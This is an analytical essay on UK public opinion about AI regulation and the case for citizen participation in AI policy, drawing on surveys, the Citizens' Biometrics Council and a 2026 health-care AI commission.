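The case for outreach rests partly on an Ipsos survey of 3,727 UK adults from mid-2025. Among people who had never used AI, 56% saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of weekly users. Jakob Mökander, a co-author, argues that people need to see that AI will work for them, "not happen to them". Using AI may well reassure some people, but those who already like it are also more likely to use it. A lecture series would do little for someone who worries that a computer will wrongly refuse her benefits.

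Helen Margetts, who worked on both waves, also contributed to the Tony Blair Institute's paper. In the March 2025 press release she drew a different lesson from Field Reid's, saying the findings showed the importance of the government's promise to fund regulators to build up their AI expertise. Two researchers on the same survey could disagree because the survey didn't establish whether new laws or better-funded regulators would do more for trust. Their positions are closer than the headlines suggest, since Margetts says enthusiasm for AI is strongly related to trust in public institutions to manage and regulate it, and Modhvadia and the wave-two team also want the regulators funded.

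Distrust of government is a problem for both plans. In Diffusion's survey, 80% distrusted the UK government's ability to control AI. Independent regulators were the most popular of the institutions tested. This supports Field Reid's emphasis on independence and suggests that ministers would be poor messengers for an outreach campaign. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* reviews British and American research and also reports broad support for regulation, with little trust in either companies or governments to carry it out alone.

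### The risk of a backlash

More than half of people in Britain had tried a chatbot by 2026, despite the lack of an AI law. Still, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, people are anxious about using AI tools because of security and privacy. In the Tony Blair Institute's survey, 38% gave a lack of trust in AI's outputs as their main barrier to using it. Nobody has shown that these people would use AI more if Britain regulated it, and a law may not make someone who thinks chatbots make things up any keener to use them.

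Field Reid's warning is more convincing when applied to organisations. Parker cites a study by the Royal College of General Practitioners and the Nuffield Trust in which a large majority of GPs saw the lack of regulatory oversight as a barrier to adopting AI. She also says that many police forces have held back from newer biometric technology because they lacked a clear legal framework. Doctors and police chiefs are accountable for mistakes, so a law that makes clear who is liable could change what they do, even if most patients never hear of it.

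Black and Asian respondents were more positive than average about language models, so a backlash from minority groups is also more likely to be against particular uses, such as police facial recognition, than against AI as a whole. Rules on police use of AI might prevent it without a general AI bill.

### From December 2025 to December 2026

*UK public wants independent AI regulation and regulator, survey indicates* (Hersey, 2025) reports that Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, effectively dismissed an overarching AI bill the day before the institute's survey came out. She told a parliamentary committee that she did not want a "big all-encompassing bill" and would look for specific areas that need regulation.

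Field Reid's colleagues responded much as she had in March. In CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*, Nuala Polo of the institute says people who don't trust the government to protect them are less likely to adopt new technologies. Her colleague Michael Birtwistle compares AI with food, aviation and medicines, where companies have strong incentives to manage harm. The survey also found that 84% of respondents were concerned the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI.

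In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). In a speech on 30 November, published by the Prime Minister's Office as *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

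Disclosure and independent checks are close to the powers people in wave two wanted regulators to have. But international principles alone would not allow a British regulator to take a dangerous product off the market. Parliament would still have to pass a law for that, and as of early December 2026 the government had not introduced a general AI bill.

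## Her case for public participation in AI policy

Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia (2023) argued in *What do the public think about AI?* that the people AI affects should also have a part in decisions about it. They published the review a few days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to which Britain had invited governments, leading AI companies and researchers. The review, which also summarises earlier research on public attitudes, is the fullest statement of Field Reid's position, although she wrote it with two colleagues. Research Live's *Ada Lovelace Institute publishes AI evidence review* quotes her as saying that governing AI "requires the meaningful involvement of people and communities", particularly those it affects most.

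The review gives four reasons, which call for different kinds of participation. The most demanding is legitimacy. Anna Colom told Research Live that a decision about AI is not legitimate unless it draws on the views and experiences of the people it affects most. This is a claim about what people are owed, so it would hold even if involving them did not improve the decision. Asking people for their views and then ignoring them would not meet this standard.

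The review also argues that people who live with a technology notice harms that experts miss. It quotes a young Black man who asked whether the stigma he already faces would affect how facial recognition is used, since people like him "get stopped for no reason". An engineer can measure how often a camera makes mistakes without learning much about what happens to the people it picks out. But good interviews would often be enough if this were the only reason for involving people.

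People also ask for a say. In one study, participants wanted decision-makers to give the public's views the same consideration as anyone else's. In another, Scottish children aged 7 to 11 wanted a say in AI systems that use data about them. Most of this evidence comes from people who had agreed to take part in a study about technology, and who are probably keener than most to be involved.

Finally, the review warns that ignoring the public could lead to resistance. Its best example is contact tracing during the pandemic, when some interviewees said they mistrusted central government partly because it seemed to have ignored citizens and experts. Their account of their own mistrust doesn't show that a citizens' jury would have persuaded more people to install the app.

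### How the team made the review

The team searched online by keyword, added the institute's own research and studies from professional contacts, and kept those it considered sound. The methodology section doesn't include the criteria for this judgement. The final selection comprised 14 representative surveys, nine deliberative processes, six interview or focus-group studies and one peer research study, in which members of a community do the research themselves. Most are British, and the great majority date from 2018 or later.

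Field Reid and colleagues found broadly the same attitudes across these methods. People welcomed AI in science and in diagnosing disease, but worried about it making decisions on jobs, loans or benefits. They wanted independent regulation, a way to appeal, and some involvement in decisions that affect them.

For the last of these, the team relies heavily on the institute's own projects, including a council on biometrics, citizens' juries on pandemic data and the peer research study. The team writes that the institute was founded on the principle that decisions about AI can't be legitimate without the people most affected. The institute therefore held this conclusion before the team reviewed the evidence, and a quick search that doesn't aim to be complete could easily miss studies that contradict it. It helps that a public dialogue for the NHS AI Lab, which the institute did not run, reached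 similar conclusions. The team admits that the evidence includes too few people from minority ethnic groups and comes mostly from English-speaking Western countries.

### Why surveys are not enough

The review ranks research methods by how much influence they give participants, using a scale from the International Association for Public Participation. Surveys, interviews and focus groups count as consultation, the lowest level in the ranking. Deliberation and co-designed research can go further by involving people, collaborating with them or empowering them to decide. How far they go depends mainly on whether anyone acts on the results.

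Surveys rank low because researchers write the questions in advance and people answer from what they already know, without having to give reasons or listen to anyone who disagrees. Participants in the institute's *Making good* research, for example, were wary of programmes that start from AI instead of a social problem. Researchers would be unlikely to learn this from a questionnaire about AI, because it also starts from AI.

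However, the public's influence depends more on what decision-makers have promised than on the method. A referendum, like a survey, puts a closed question to a large number of people, yet it can change a constitution, while a citizens' jury can discuss a subject well for weeks and change nothing. The ranking is a useful warning against calling a poll "participation", but it is little help in judging which method gives the best evidence.

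### The Citizens' Biometrics Council

The institute's Citizens' Biometrics Council met between February and October 2020. According to Peppin's *The Citizens’ Biometrics Council* (2021), a market research agency recruited its 50 members from the Bristol and Manchester areas. The agency sought a mix of ages, backgrounds and attitudes to data rather than choosing members at random. Members were paid for each workshop. Three smaller groups, for people from ethnic minorities, disabled people and LGBTQI+ people, suggested topics beforehand and commented on the findings.

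Peppin says the workshops lasted 60 hours. Each member was originally meant to attend three weekends, which is 36 hours at most, so 60 is probably the total for the two cities. Members questioned police strategists, technology developers, regulators, campaigners and academics. The pandemic interrupted the process for several months, and the later sessions took place online.

Several of the Council's 30 recommendations called for new laws and an independent body with real powers, such as licensing the collection of biometric data. Another was that companies should not introduce biometrics on a large scale until the laws were in place. Members had mixed views on crime prevention. Cameras watching crowds outside a railway station seemed acceptable to them, but body-worn cameras did not, because members thought they disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic people.

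These recommendations came from several small discussion groups, and the institute did not ask the whole Council to agree on them, so we don't know how many of the 50 members wanted a licensing body. The institute also chose the speakers and reading material. In 2019 it had called for a moratorium on facial recognition, which is close to what the Council recommended for large-scale use. An oversight group that included experts on the technology industry advised on keeping the process balanced, which makes a deliberate slant unlikely, but a different organiser might still have got different recommendations.

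The Council had some influence. The ICO considered the Council's recommendations when drafting guidance on biometric data, and in November 2022 it put its proposals to 30 Council members in three online workshops. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Listening to the public* (2023), members welcomed the guidance but doubted that the ICO had the power or staff to enforce it. One said that Elon Musk could easily pay a fine of a couple of million pounds. Of the 29 who answered, 25 thought rules mattered more than guidance.

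The ICO said the discussions helped it frame what the law expects of organisations. But the ICO could only explain existing law, and many Council members wanted a new law. According to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute questions legality of facial recognition in UK*, Britain still had no single law on biometrics in May 2025 and relied on a patchwork of legislation. In her foreword to the 2023 report, Field Reid wrote that government interest in these methods should come with scrutiny of whether the results meaningfully inform policy. By that standard, the Council got a regulator to listen but had much less effect on Parliament.

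### When participation changes a decision

Field Reid and colleagues give Ireland as an example of deliberation that led to a change in policy. In the best-known Irish case, 99 citizens chosen at random recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. Their recommendation had an official route to a decision. A parliamentary committee took it up, and the electorate had the final say in a 2018 referendum, in which two-thirds of voters approved the change.

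The London borough of Newham has a standing assembly of residents. Because it is permanent, it can ask the council what became of its earlier advice, which is difficult for a group that disbands after its last workshop. The 2021 Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis lacked such a connection, and no body with power over climate policy had to act on its conclusions. Its independent evaluators thought it had become a potential player in climate governance, but that it also showed how hard it is to influence global institutions.

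The team concludes that processes like these need a firm link to decision-makers. This is convincing as far as influence goes, but the review has much less evidence on whether the resulting decisions are any better.

### The 2026 deliberation on AI in health care

In a more recent case, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices, launched a commission in September 2025 on how Britain should regulate AI in health care. The commission's research partner, an independent charity called the Health Foundation, worked with Ipsos to hold workshops for members of the public in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff in March and April 2026. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* reports 78 participants, while the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare reports 75.

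Accuracy was the participants' highest priority. They generally expected an AI tool to perform at least as well as the relevant clinician would with enough time. They wanted shorter waits, but only once accuracy and human oversight were assured. They accepted lighter rules for low-risk uses such as administration. Thornton, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *The public’s views on the regulation of AI in health care*, conclude that support for AI in this field depends on strong safeguards.

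In wave two, only 8% of people put the most accurate decision ahead of an explanation. The workshops asked a different question, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that people may care more about accuracy when they have a particular medical use in mind and time to think about it. The 2023 review also found that the trade-off depends on context, including how serious the consequences are.

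The commission's representatives helped design the workshops and could attend as observers, and its core members received a briefing on the findings. The commission reported in September 2026. According to the MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026), its central conclusion was that regulation should become more proportionate and cover a product's whole life. Participants had asked for both. The government accepted all 44 recommendations.

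But health professionals and industry had asked for much the same, so the workshops may only have confirmed what the commission was going to recommend anyway. In Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026), the commission's chair, Alastair Denniston, says that more than 12,000 patients, clinicians and members of the public shaped the recommendations. Fewer than 1% of them can have attended these workshops.

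The commission also received 761 responses to an open call for evidence. Among respondents who were patients or members of the public, 77% thought existing regulation was somewhat or too loose, while 65% of industry respondents thought it was somewhat or too restrictive. People with strong opinions are more likely to answer a call like this. The workshop participants were more moderate and wanted strict scrutiny for risky tools and an easier route for the rest. This is a good argument for inviting a mixed group of people instead of relying on whoever writes in.

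The commission's separate workshops with 26 people from underserved groups support the argument about lived experience. Unpaid carers warned of a two-tier system in which people with complex needs or little internet access lose out as services become more efficient. People with a learning disability wanted plain explanations and firm limits on AI in high-stakes decisions. A general sample of 78 would probably include only one or two people with a learning disability, so it could easily miss their concerns.

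### The case against

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes a broad case against calls for more people to be more involved in more decisions about AI. He thinks such participation meets no real need for legitimacy and duplicates the work of existing institutions. He also argues that it takes a lot of time and money, which can create new injustices, and that participants may overlook moral problems. He would rather make the public bodies that already take decisions more democratic.

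Himmelreich's argument is a serious challenge to the claim about legitimacy. Many products affect people, and nobody thinks each one needs a citizens' jury. The argument is weaker where the state uses AI on people who have no alternative, such as benefit claimants. An election every few years gives them little influence over the software that assesses their claims. The two sides may also be closer in practice than in theory. The health commission, an official body that let the public take part but kept control of its advice, looks fairly similar to what Himmelreich recommends.

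Field Reid and colleagues warn against participation washing, which means involving the public without letting them affect the decision, and say that governments must commit to taking the results seriously. This is sensible advice, but it makes their case hard to test, because they can blame any failure on a lack of commitment. The government could address this by publishing a reply to every recommendation, with reasons for any it rejects, so that outsiders could see whether the public had changed anything.

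Cost and speed are practical problems. The institute started planning the Biometrics Council in September 2019 and published its report in March 2021, although the pandemic caused part of the delay. When the ICO reconvened the Council, the budget allowed for no more than 30 people at £130 each, or £3,900 before paying for facilitators and staff. But the health workshops took place within two months, and the commission they advised reported within a year of its launch. Reconvening an existing group also saves time. Of the original 50 members, 32 volunteered again within 48 hours and needed little reintroduction to the subject, but members of a reconvened group are even less typical of the public.

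Another worry is that AI is too technical for ordinary people to judge. In one recommendation, the Council said biometric systems should be 99% accurate for police use and at least 95% accurate elsewhere. In another, it demanded 100%. None of these figures is a workable standard on its own. If a camera scans 10,000 innocent people and wrongly flags 1% of them, the police get 100 false alerts. Engineers are better at working out such numbers, but they have no special expertise in deciding how many wrongful stops are worth one arrest. Public deliberation is more useful for questions like that than for setting technical thresholds.

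The Council's small size is also a fair objection. The institute accepts that 50 people can't be statistically representative, and it deliberately included extra people from groups that biometrics might harm. In a survey for the ICO, 63% of people were comfortable with the police using facial recognition, which is more than a reader of the Council's recommendations might expect. Deliberation is better for learning why people object and what would reassure them than for measuring how many object. A government could sensibly use a citizens' jury to develop proposals and then a survey to measure support for them.

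### Do people want to take part?

In wave two, half of respondents said they didn't feel represented in decisions about AI, while 27% said they did. This supports the view that people feel shut out, but someone who feels unrepresented may want a better MP or a tougher regulator rather than a direct role. About three in ten chose an oversight committee with citizen involvement as one of the bodies that should be most responsible for AI safety, compared with 58% for an independent regulator.

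In Northern Ireland, 48% chose the committee. Northern Ireland has less than 3% of the UK's population, so this figure probably comes from only about 100 people and could be wrong by ten points either way.

The question was about responsibility for safety, so people who would like citizens to advise a regulator had no obvious way to say so. The result still suggests that most people would prefer a professional body to do the work. That is compatible with a modest version of Field Reid's argument, because a citizens' jury needs only a few dozen willing people, and everyone else can benefit without taking part. A system that needed large numbers of people to give up their free time for AI policy would be harder to justify.
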